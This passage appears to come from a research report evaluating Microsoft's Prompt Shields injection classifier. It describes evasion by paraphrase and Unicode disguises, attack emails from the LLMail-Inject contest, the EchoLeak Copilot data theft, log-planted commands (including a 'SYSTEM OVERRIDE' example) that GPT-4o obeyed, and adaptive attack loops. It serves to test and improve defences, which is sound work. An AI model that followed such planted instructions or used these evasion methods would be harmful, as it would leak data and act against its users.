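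Poor grammar matters less here than in Morris and colleagues' work, because a language model can follow an ungrammatical command. A change of meaning matters more, because an attacker who wants a patient's records gains nothing if the altered text passes the classifier but is no longer a request for those records.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this loss for other detectors. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 working or attempted injections, told to keep the instruction but make it read like ordinary document text. For each detector, the study kept the paraphrases that scored lowest. The original injections succeeded against a small language model 35 times out of 91, compared with 14 times for the versions chosen to evade a Prompt Guard detector and 18 for those chosen to evade one from Protect AI.

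Those attacks lost about half their effectiveness or more when paraphrased to get past the detector, even though the paraphrasing model was instructed to preserve the instruction. Paraphrasing a whole text changes it more than replacing a word or two, so the altered injections in Hackett and colleagues' study could have lost less. The researchers released the original and altered texts, so others could have people judge whether each altered text still contains the same request as the original.

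## Comparative benchmarks: missed attacks and false alarms

Evasion tests measure how well a classifier detects disguised attacks, but customers also need to know how often it misses plain attacks and flags harmless text. In three published comparisons that report both, Prompt Shields caught 26% to 33% of the attacks and flagged from almost none to 2.4% of the harmless texts. Two of the comparisons come from competitors, and the third tested an early version of the service.

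### A base-rate example

Suppose a company screens 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain attacks, with a classifier that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 documents with attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless documents | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the company's 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are real attacks. If attacks made up half the documents, as they do in many test sets, about 99% of the alerts would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

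When attacks are rare, the false positive rate affects the share of alerts that are real attacks far more than the detection rate does. A classifier that caught all 100 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless documents would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 47%.

### Prompt Shields beside other detectors

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, by Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research (2025), compared 15 defences on a large collection of public prompts. NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, ran Prompt Shields and a rival Amazon service on its own test suite in July 2026. GuardionAI, another vendor, publishes an undated leaderboard called *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. All three testers included a product from their own company.

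| Test | Test set | Prompt Shields: detection | Prompt Shields: false positives | Tester's own product: detection | Tester's own product: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, February 2025 | 2,220 attacks and 19,870 harmless prompts | 26.4% | About 0.2% | 92.1% | About 3.6% |
| NeuralTrust, July 2026 | 10,800 jailbreaks and 10,800 harmless prompts | 33.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 2.3% |
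| GuardionAI, undated | Prompts in several languages | 27.9% | 2.4% | 84.6% | 16.3% |

The false positive rates in the first row are calculated from the published precision, the share of alerts that flagged real attacks. For Prompt Shields, the rate is equivalent to about 37 false alarms in 19,870 harmless prompts.

In every row, the tester's own product caught roughly three times as many attacks as Prompt Shields and flagged many more harmless texts. GuardionAI ranks its product first by F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision, although the product flagged about one harmless text in six. The published rates suggest that more than half the texts in the test set were attacks, and the product's 88% precision depends on that high proportion. At the leaderboard's rates, GuardionAI's product would produce about 85 real alerts and 16,300 false ones among the 100,000 documents in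 the example, while Prompt Shields would produce about 28 real alerts and 2,400 false ones.

Alice (2025), a fourth vendor, tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts. It also ranked itself first, with a false positive rate of 5.4%, and described Azure's results as mixed.

### What the testers counted as an attack

IBM's figure of 26.4% needs the most caution, because many of the prompts IBM counted as attacks don't fit Microsoft's definition. The collections include Do-Not-Answer, AttaQ and Harmful Behaviours, which are mostly plain harmful requests with no attempt to override any rules.

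Zizzo and colleagues split their data into two parts. The Azure service caught 58.5% of the 376 attacks in the smaller part, which include well-known role-play jailbreaks. The paper gives the same Azure figures for the larger part, but this must be a copying error, because the stated accuracy of 98.3% is arithmetically possible only for the smaller part. The combined results imply that the service caught about 20% of the 1,844 attacks in the larger part, which contains most of the plain harmful requests.

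The researchers also used an old API version to call the jailbreak endpoint. It dated from October 2023, before the service became Prompt Shields.

In NeuralTrust's tests, Prompt Shields caught 70% of attempts to override instructions, 53% of attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions, 42% of role-play attacks and 18% of attacks split into pieces. It caught none of the attacks that NeuralTrust calls indirect. That result is hard to interpret because NeuralTrust doesn't say whether it used the API's prompt field or its document field, and Microsoft doesn't claim that Prompt Shields checks the prompt field for most of the commands that make a document dangerous. NeuralTrust also has a separate test set for instructions hidden in outside content, but it reports only its own model's detection rate of 99.8% and no result for Azure.

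Prompt Shields caught 46% of the English jailbreaks and 25% to 37% of those in each of the eight other languages. The variation outside English had little to do with whether Microsoft lists a language as one the classifier was trained on, since Prompt Shields did slightly better in Galician, which isn't listed, than in German, which is.

### NeuralTrust's 59-point lead

NeuralTrust claims that its model leads Prompt Shields by 59 percentage points (92.0 versus 33.0) "at matched false-positive rates", but the rates don't match. NeuralTrust's model flagged 2.3% of the 10,800 harmless prompts, or about 248. Prompt Shields' rate was published as 0.000, which means it flagged at most five.

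A matched comparison would require raising the threshold of NeuralTrust's model until it also flagged almost nothing, then counting the attacks it still caught. At the strictest setting in the published results, the model detects 91.2% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.1%, so the size of its lead at an equal false positive rate is unknown, though it could still be large.

NeuralTrust acknowledges that it had a further advantage because it built the test suite around its own attack categories and industry scenarios. It calls the results for other providers indicative. The suite is internal, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not whether the prompts are fair or correctly labelled.

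Two products in the same table can be compared directly because they had the same false positive rate, 0.000. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, at its most permissive setting, caught 74.1% of the jailbreaks, 41 percentage points more than Prompt Shields. NeuralTrust has no obvious reason to favour one rival over the other, so this result is more worrying for Microsoft than the headline one.

But GuardionAI's leaderboard shows the opposite order. Prompt Shields caught 27.9% of attacks and Bedrock only 5.7%, although Bedrock also flagged fewer harmless texts (0.3%). Different settings, versions or test prompts could explain part of the reversal, but neither ranking is safe to generalise.

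Lakera, which sells a competing detector, designed its PINT benchmark to avoid some of these problems. The 3,007 English inputs include real chatbot messages, long public documents and harmless texts that use the vocabulary of attacks. Lakera keeps the inputs secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the labels. Some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database. Its announcement of the benchmark includes no score for Prompt Shields.

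### Attacks surrounded by ordinary text

The comparisons so far mostly used stand-alone prompts. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested Prompt Shields on instructions hidden in cloud logs, which are records of software's errors and activity. An attacker can often get text into a log by causing an error, because the error message repeats what the user typed. An AI agent that reads the log to diagnose a fault may then mistake the planted text for a recommended fix. A typical entry contains a permission error and a note that, under a numbered company procedure, the fix is to give the service much wider access.

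Prompt Shields flagged 1 of the 32 attacks, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor flagged none. Protect AI's detector flagged one attack and one of the ten harmless logs that Shah used as controls. Several of the planted commands would raise privileges or steal data, so they fit Microsoft's classes for document attacks. In a separate part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the planted command word for word in 52.5% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

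Shah reports that the guardrails caught the same instructions when he removed the log formatting around them, so the surrounding text seems to have hidden them. This result makes it unlikely that the classifier didn't recognise the instructions themselves, or that Shah used the wrong input field.

The test is small, so with 1 detection in 32, the true detection rate for such attacks could plausibly be as high as 16%. Ten harmless logs are also too few to give a useful estimate of the false positive rate, since a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a rate of 26%. Shah works for Amazon, a competitor of Microsoft, but did the study independently and released the test data.

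Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured a similar effect more closely in other detectors. Their paper, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven downloadable guards, not including Prompt Shields, on legal contracts. They scored each planted instruction alone and then inside a contract. Protect AI's first detector flagged three of four bluntly worded instructions alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only two of the four alone, but 90% of the contracts containing those two. Dilution by ordinary text is therefore a weakness of particular detectors, and a test on short prompts won't show which ones have it.

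### False alarms depend on what the classifier reads

None of the 2026 studies in this part included Prompt Shields, but they tested detectors that do the same job. Their results show that a customer can learn little from a single false positive rate.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without an attacker or a language model, so every output was harmless. Individual detectors flagged between 0% and 93.1% of these outputs.

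The flagged text was often trivial. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Protect AI's second detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the customer-service records in τ-bench. Because an agent usually calls several tools for each task, those errors would have interrupted 69% of the AgentDojo tasks. A Foundry agent stops when Prompt Shields flags a tool response, so it would be useful to know the equivalent figure for Microsoft's classifier.

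Contracts were even harder to screen because they are full of orders about what a party shall or shall not do, and Heimann and colleagues counted a contract as flagged if any piece of it was. Two of the eleven guards flagged all 510 contracts in a public collection. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none, but it was no better than chance at telling a contract with a planted instruction from the same contract without one. The researchers concluded that no guard in the test was usable for this purpose or clearly better than a list of five text patterns.

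Large models also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI search company Perplexity, tested whether general-purpose models could spot web pages containing prompt injections, most of them built around attacks from live websites. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the harmless pages. Perplexity's own small detector did better, but its false positive rate rose from 1.35% to 7.40% when it received the same pages as simplified text instead of HTML.

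Developers also can't always fix false alarms by moving the threshold. Shire and Kim trained a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 in an ordinary test, but it flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics. They tried every threshold for their three detectors and found none that kept F1 at or above 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts.

### Detection rankings that don't transfer

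Liu also compared detection rates with each detector's threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order).

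The training data explains at least part of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on more than a thousand complete BIPIA texts. Its training data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it detected those attacks inside tool outputs no better than attacks it wasn't trained on. Horizon Labs trained its detector, which led on both agent benchmarks, on text in the form that agents receive and used no material from any of the test benchmarks.

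Microsoft hasn't published Prompt Shields' training data, so nobody outside the company can do the same check. NeuralTrust and GuardionAI disagree about Amazon and Microsoft, as one would expect from Liu's results.

Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) warn in *CorrectGuard* that benchmark results may be a poor guide to a guardrail's performance in production. When privacy commitments prevent a provider's staff from reading customers' inputs, the provider can see what the guardrail decided but not whether it was right. This may limit what Microsoft knows about Prompt Shields in real use. The study tested three guardrails, all open models from other companies. They missed between 46% and 59% of attacks across 13 datasets and flagged between 6% and 10% of harmless texts. Faulkner and colleagues mention Azure's service but did not test it.

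### Why a vendor might accept more missed attacks

Microsoft may have set a high threshold for Prompt Shields to spare customers false alarms. This would be consistent with its low false positive rates in the head-to-head tests and could partly explain its low detection rates, including the 58.92% that Hackett and colleagues measured on unaltered attacks. This is a hypothesis, as Microsoft has published neither the threshold nor its reasons for choosing it.

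Vendors have a commercial reason to accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms. Customers notice every blocked email and stalled agent, and may switch the filter off if there are too many, but they may never notice an attack that got through. In the 100,000-document example, suppose the vendor raises the threshold so that detection falls from 90% to 60% and the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The classifier now misses 40 attacks instead of 10, but it flags only about 100 harmless documents instead of 999, and 38% of the alerts are real.

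Other detectors have missed many attacks when set to keep false alarms low. When Jacob and colleagues raised the threshold of Meta's first Prompt Guard, its false positive rate fell from 2.91% to 1.03%, but its detection rate fell from 22.82% to 12.81%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested detectors on injections that act on a trigger. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 52.7% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, the best result among the released detectors tested, which did not include Prompt Shields.

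Hackett and colleagues didn't measure false positives when they tested Prompt Shields alongside other detectors, but Liu and Heimann and colleagues later did for three of the other detectors.

| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | Harmless general text flagged | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38.31% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.59% |
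| Azure Prompt Shields | 58.92% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84.15% | 3.8% | 30.1% | 60.61% |
| Meta Prompt Guard, version 1 | 99.85% | 5.8% | 31.9% | 17.42% |

The two detectors that caught more attacks than Prompt Shields also flag a lot of harmless text. Meta's detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged 32% of ordinary tool outputs. Prompt Shields' middling detection rate could reflect a more cautious balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but a comparison with only three other detectors is weak evidence for that. The contract figures come from a private collection of 683 contracts.

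A classifier can, however, keep its false positive rate low without missing four attacks in ten. Bedrock caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as Prompt Shields in NeuralTrust's test with equally few false alarms, and Horizon Labs' detector caught 82% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of the misses behind the 58.92% figure may also be requests that Microsoft never meant the user prompt shield to flag.

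Anyone with an Azure account could test part of the hypothesis by sending Prompt Shields the 1,410 harmless texts that Hackett and colleagues left out. If it flagged many of them, caution about raising false alarms couldn't explain the missed attacks. If it flagged almost none, the hypothesis would remain possible, but only Microsoft could test the rest of it, by lowering the threshold and counting how many of the missed attacks the classifier then caught.

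## Attackers who adapt: the email contest and EchoLeak

Most benchmarks give a classifier a fixed list of attacks and count how many it flags, but a real attacker can change a blocked email and send it again. Shire and Kim acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, where the attacker gets no feedback from the detector and never revises a text.

In two cases, attackers did revise their attacks. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft helped to run, knew they were facing Prompt Shields, and in one scenario 60% of teams completed an attack against it. In EchoLeak, security researchers stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, with an email that Copilot's injection classifier didn't stop. Microsoft hasn't documented that classifier as Prompt Shields.

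### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of attacks, and an attacker writes 20 versions of the same email. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%. With 50 versions, it would be 92%. Real versions resemble one another, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the next, which lowers these chances. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than one who guesses.

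*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that the same logic applies to prompt-injection defences in general, because an attacker can use any attack and needs only one to work. It found that the developers of several published defences had never tested them against attacks tailored to them.

Attackers who know which defence is in place can also look for texts unlike the attacks in a fixed test, which usually predate the defence and may have been used to train it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attacked twelve defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It concludes that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easier ones to defeat.

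Chen and colleagues automated adaptive testing with BrowseSafe-Adapt, a program built from their collection of hostile web pages. The program first tries the injection already on the page. If that fails, a critic component reviews what the agent did and why the attack failed, and a generator uses that feedback to write a new version. The program resets the agent's environment before each attempt. From time to time, it drops its current line of revisions and starts again from the original injection and the best versions so far.

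The size of the effect varies between studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On one small language model, the fixed attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average and the adaptive ones in 41.8%. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a vulnerable subset of 40, so some of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases.

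*AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. PIGuard, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, cut the fixed attack's success rate to 0.0% on every model tested. Adaptive attacks had some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. In a few cases, mainly against weak defences, they did worse than the fixed attack. A defence that withstands an adaptive test may still fail against a more skilled attacker.

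These studies tested other defences, and their attackers sometimes had more information than Prompt Shields reveals. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes the high success rates in this field to attackers who can see a model's internals or locate its decision boundary. In their word-level tests, Hackett and colleagues adapted to Prompt Shields' labels, but they aimed only to get past the classifier. The email contest also required participants to make a language model act.

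### How the email contest worked

LLMail-Inject ran from 9 December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft and its partners simulated an email service with an assistant that could search a user's mail, answer questions about it and send messages. Participants played the attacker. In each attempt, they wrote the user one email intended to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. They couldn't see the assistant's answers.

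There were four scenarios.

| Scenario | What the user asks for | What the attacker must overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Little surrounding text |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | More surrounding text |
| 3 | An answer about a particular topic | The search must also select the attacker's email |
| 4 | An answer about a particular topic | As in scenario 3, and the message sent must contain data from the mailbox |

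The organisers paired each scenario with one of five defences and one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which made 40 levels. Prompt Shields was the only defence in eight of them. The others relied on Spotlighting, on a second language model that judged whether the text contained an attack, on TaskTracker, or on all the defences together. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after the model reads the emails, to detect whether they have drawn it away from the user's task.

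When Microsoft announced the contest, it called the classifier "PromptShield", but it meant its own service, not the academic detector of that name. The announcement cites Zarfati's launch post for the classifier, and Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) calls it Prompt Shields.

After each attempt, the contest software showed participants whether the search had retrieved their email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had called the sending tool, and whether the resulting message had the right recipient and content. They could therefore tell whether an email had been blocked or had passed the classifier without making the model follow its instructions, and revise it accordingly.

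The rules allowed each team one entry a minute, or about 60,000 over the six weeks originally planned. They also banned automated systems, but Microsoft provided an API for submitting entries, so it is unclear how much teams could automate.

### Passing the classifier and completing the attack

Participants made 370,724 submissions in this first phase. When it ended, Microsoft counted 621 participants in 224 teams, or about 1,650 submissions per team. Abdelnabi and colleagues report 839 participants and 292 teams in total, which probably includes people who joined for the second phase. Many submissions were repeats, as expected when a team can try the same email on several levels.

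In the fourth scenario with GPT-4o-mini, Abdelnabi and colleagues report these team success rates:

| Defence | Team success rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields alone | 60.0% |
| All defences together | 16.6% |

The 60% is the share of teams that completed the whole attack, so it can't be compared with the evasion rates from Hackett and colleagues, which are shares of texts. A team needed only one working email. If it sent 500 and only the last one worked, it would count as a success, although 99.8% of its emails had failed.

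Prompt Shields may not have stopped all of the other 40% of teams. Some may have got an email past the classifier, but the search then didn't select it, the model ignored it, or the assistant sent the wrong data. The contest also had no level without a defence, so the result doesn't show how many successes Prompt Shields prevented. It prevented few if only 70% of teams could have completed the attack against an undefended assistant, and many more if all of them could have.

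The classifier's own performance is clearer from its detection rates on the contest emails, which ranged from 42.5% to 67.8%. A company can use these rates to estimate how many hostile emails will reach its model, but the team results are more informative if it is worried about one persistent attacker.

Combining the defences cut the team success rate by nearly three-quarters. An email then had to get past every detector and still get the model to follow its instructions despite Spotlighting's warning about the text. The figure doesn't show how much Prompt Shields contributed, or whether just two of the defences would have worked as well as all of them.

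The scoring gave teams good reason to work on the hardest levels. The first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points, and the organisers reduced everyone's score for that level by 15% for each team that solved it. The first team therefore kept 34,000 points if no other team solved the level, but fewer than 8,000 if ten teams did. Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the low success rate against the combined defences.

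On the other hand, a team gained nothing by solving the same level twice, so most had little reason to perfect an attack once it had worked. Because most submissions came from people who were still experimenting, the overall success rate is a poor measure of how reliable a finished attack would be.

According to Microsoft, the top two teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35. Eight levels used Prompt Shields alone and another eight used the full combination of defenses, so a team that failed only four levels must have beaten at least four of each kind. The winning team had only one member. Two of the top four teams came from Trend Micro, a security company, but another prizewinner described the contest as beginner-friendly and more like solving a puzzle.

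### A second phase with stronger defences

A follow-up contest, Re:LLMail-Inject, began on 13 March 2025 and drew 90,916 submissions. The organisers reused two of the scenarios and changed much of the rest. Microsoft says it added a new blocklist designed to stop the first phase's successful entries and paraphrases of them, cleaned the input text, revised the judge's prompt, and used newer models for TaskTracker. It also rewrote the assistant's instructions and the user's question to discourage the model from following instructions in emails, and upgraded to "the latest Prompt Shields model".

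With so many changes at once, a lower success rate in the second phase wouldn't show that Prompt Shields had improved. The detection rates are better evidence, because the researchers ran both versions of the classifier on the emails from both phases.

The two versions' detection rates fell by almost the same amount on the later emails, even though the participants who wrote those emails faced only the newer version. If they had mainly exploited quirks of the new classifier, its detection rate should have fallen much further than the old one's. More likely, the blocklist stopped the approaches that had worked before, so participants switched to new ones that neither version detected well.

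The newer version's 67.8% on the first-phase emails may also overstate its performance. Microsoft had those emails before it introduced the update, and it continually retrains Prompt Shields on known techniques. Some of the emails could therefore have been in the training data, though Microsoft didn't say in its announcement whether they were. The 48.7% on the second-phase emails is a safer measure of how that version handled new attacks from people who knew about it.

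### How close the contest came to a real document attack

Of the published tests of Prompt Shields, the contest comes closest to a real document attack. The instructions were in an email from someone else, mixed in with other emails, and the user asked an ordinary question. Most of the other tests used short, stand-alone prompts. Shah's cloud-log test put instructions inside realistic text, but nobody revised its attacks after a failure.

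In some ways the contest was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants knew the kind of request the user would make and got a report on every failure. Someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger usually learns nothing unless the attack works. Participants could also fail hundreds of times without alerting a security team.

But in other ways the contest was harder than a real attack. The winner pointed out to Microsoft that a real attacker would test an email on their own account first and read the assistant's reply. The organisers also kept the name of the sending tool secret and removed it from any email. And the prize money totalled $10,000, while access to an executive's mailbox could be worth far more to a criminal.

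The two language models are from 2024. A newer model might refuse more of the instructions, which would lower the rate of completed attacks but not the number of emails the classifier missed. The detection rates are also dated, because Microsoft has had more than a year and a half to update Prompt Shields since the second phase began.

Microsoft sponsored the contest and employed ten of its twelve organisers. The other two came from ISTA, an Austrian research institute, and ETH Zurich. Under the official rules, Microsoft employees and the two institutions' staff and students couldn't enter. Microsoft's researchers still chose the scenarios, the versions of the classifier and the threshold for the detection rates, any of which could have affected the results.

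There is little sign that they used this influence to make the product look good. They published detection rates below 50% for a service Microsoft sells, and the company released the submissions as an open dataset. Other researchers can run their own detectors on those emails or send them to the current version of Prompt Shields. But a high score now would be hard to interpret, because the emails, which were new to the classifier in 2025, are now a fixed public test set.

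### EchoLeak

In January 2025, during the contest, the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim's research group published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

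*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that an outsider could send an employee one email and later obtain confidential data from Copilot without the employee clicking anything. The email got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier, but it also had to defeat several other protections before any data could leave the company.

Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability, but its official description, as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, refers to "AI command injection" and doesn't mention a classifier. The account of how the email got past detection comes from Aim, whose researchers could see that the attack worked but probably not how the classifier labeled the email. Their result shows only that the classifier didn't stop the email. The obvious explanation is that it failed to detect the attack, but a filter that flagged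 the email without blocking it would have looked the same from outside.

Aim also had a product to promote, and Ravia's article ends by recommending the company's guardrails. Ravia describes the classifier as easy to bypass but doesn't say how many drafts the researchers tried. Ravia does concede that an email of this kind is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, partly because developers lack good collections of real prompt injections to train on. The contest's dataset, released the same year, partly fills that gap.

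Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores concern the possible theft of data, not how badly the classifier performed. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

### Was the classifier Prompt Shields?

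Ravia refers to "XPIA classifiers", using Microsoft's abbreviation for document attacks, and never names Prompt Shields. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, likewise describes Microsoft's XPIA filters. Microsoft says in its security documentation for Copilot that the assistant uses XPIA classifiers, but doesn't identify them. The same page mentions Azure AI Content Safety, the service in which Prompt Shields first appeared, but only in connection with harmful, offensive or violent content.

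Other Microsoft pages make the link plausible. A product post uses "XPIA" for the indirect attacks that Prompt Shields is meant to detect. The July 2025 account of Microsoft's defences lists Prompt Shields among the "techniques that we use internally" and uses Copilot as an example throughout. This is the closest Microsoft comes to saying that Copilot relied on Prompt Shields.

But it is still an inference, because XPIA is a type of attack and any classifier built to detect it could be called an XPIA classifier. Microsoft might have trained a separate one for Copilot on office documents, or used the Azure model with a different threshold. Even if the two products shared a model in early 2025, a customer who calls the Azure API today is using a later version. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a Microsoft classifier designed to detect document attacks missed one, but weaker evidence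 about Prompt Shields itself.

### What an incident can add to a contest

The contest produced rates because the organisers recorded failures as well as successes. Nobody has published the equivalent numbers for EchoLeak. Calculating a detection rate for Copilot's classifier would require knowing how many hostile emails it received and how many it blocked, but Aim's report describes only the attack that worked.

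Repeating a successful attack wouldn't solve this problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported as succeeding in 100% of repeated tests. That figure measures how reliably a finished attack worked, but not how many other attacks the product would have stopped.

EchoLeak shows that an attack email can get through in a commercial product, with the vendor's own configuration and real protections around the model. Without it, a sceptic could have argued that the contest's attacks succeeded only because its email service was artificial. But a determined researcher needs only one exception, and could find one whether the classifier catches half of all attacks or 99.9%, so EchoLeak is no reason to revise the contest's detection rates up or down.

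The contest makes EchoLeak less surprising. Hundreds of people competing for modest prizes found emails that Prompt Shields labelled harmless but that made an assistant act on them. A company that relies on a similar classifier should expect a persistent attacker to find such an email too, even if the classifier stops most crude attacks.

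## What repairs and added layers can do

Mindgard says Microsoft had strengthened Prompt Shields against disguised text by October 2024, but no published test shows how much the change helped. Tests of other detectors suggest that retraining on disguised attacks and cleaning text before classifying it both work well against disguises the developers know about. Some attacks will still get through, so an application also needs to limit what the model can do when the classifier misses one.

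### The mitigations of October 2024

When Microsoft closed the Prompt Shields case in June 2024, it told Mindgard that its team was working on fixes for upcoming updates. That October, Mindgard wrote that Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations to reduce the impact of this vulnerability" but didn't describe them or report a new test. In its 2025 summary, Mindgard still wrote that vendors were "working on fixes" and named Microsoft among those that had acknowledged the problem. A December 2025 article by Hackett and colleagues repeats the earlier findings without a retest.

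The 2025 study can't settle the matter because its tests of Prompt Shields are undated. The researchers' disclosure record for Microsoft ends in June 2024, but they contacted the other vendors in March 2025, so they may have tested Prompt Shields well before the other products.

Replacing letters with digits was among the four techniques that cut jailbreak detection to about 19% or less in 2024. In the 2025 study, Prompt Shields caught at most 21 of the 78 jailbreaks altered this way, or 27%. If the 2025 tests came after the October mitigations, at least one known disguise still worked well, but if they came before, the study can't show the mitigations' effect.

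The email contest began in December 2024, so it presumably tested a version that included the mitigations. Prompt Shields missed about 40% of the first-phase attack emails, but the published rates don't separate emails with altered characters from the rest. Only Microsoft could now measure the change directly, by running the same disguised attacks and the same disguised harmless texts on the versions from before and after the mitigations.

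### Cleaning the text first

Text normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form. Suppose Eve writes "password" with a full-width *p*, a Cyrillic letter that looks like *a*, and an invisible character in the middle. A program can clean up the word before the classifier scores it:

1. It converts styled characters to their standard forms, so the full-width *p* becomes an ordinary one.
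2. It removes invisible characters, which joins the two halves of the word.
3. It replaces look-alikes with the letters they imitate, so the Cyrillic letter becomes a Latin *a*.
4. It sends the result to the classifier, whose tokenizer now receives the ordinary word.

Unicode provides a standard procedure for the first step. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, explains that Unicode defines "canonical" and "compatibility" equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalents are different encodings of the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one character or as a letter plus an accent. Compatibility equivalents are looser matches, such as full-width and ordinary letters. Unicode treats the Cyrillic letter as a separate letter that looks the same, so neither kind of equivalence covers it and the third step needs its own table.

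The best measurements come from a related field, the detection of AI-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and then converted the text to standard forms. This restored 97% of the documents altered with zero-width characters byte for byte. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing these characters as AI-written, but only 1.0% after cleaning. For texts altered with look-alike letters, cleaning restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

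Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether Prompt Shields cleans its input. If it doesn't, cleaning would probably help it too. A customer who calls the API directly can clean the text first. But the cleaning steps wouldn't work equally well on all twelve character techniques in the 2025 study.

| Technique | Likely effect of normalisation |
|---|---|
| Full-width letters, zero-width characters, look-alike letters | Restores the text |
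| Accents, underlining | Restores the text if the program also strips added marks |
| Digits, spaces, upside-down and right-to-left text | Needs extra rules that guess the original |
| Unicode tags, emoji smuggling | Deletes the hidden message without revealing it |
| Random deletions | None |

Guessing the original letters can be difficult because the digit technique in the study uses 1 for both *i* and *l*. A program that turns every 1 into a letter will also ruin prices and dates. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, describes a clean-up program that reverses digit substitutions and repairs spacing but leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. The paper warns that its test was "a partly closed loop" because the program was undoing alterations its developers had made themselves.

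Scanners also need to decode encoded text. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payment agents, the input scanner handled look-alike characters, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but it needed separate decoders for commands written in Base64 or URL encoding. An attacker can also put one encoding inside another. To catch this, a scanner would have to keep decoding and checking the result until nothing was left to decode, according to the study, which didn't test such combinations.

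### Two copies of the same document

Cleaning only the classifier's copy of the text can make things worse. If Eve hides her instructions in Unicode tags, the program deletes them from that copy, and the classifier correctly labels the remaining text harmless. The language model then receives the original with the instructions still in it.

The application can avoid this by giving the model the cleaned copy as well. It can also treat the hidden characters as evidence of an attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text and raising an alert if cleaning removed control or format characters. It argues that checks after tokenization "begin too late" because the tokenizer may already have discarded the evidence.

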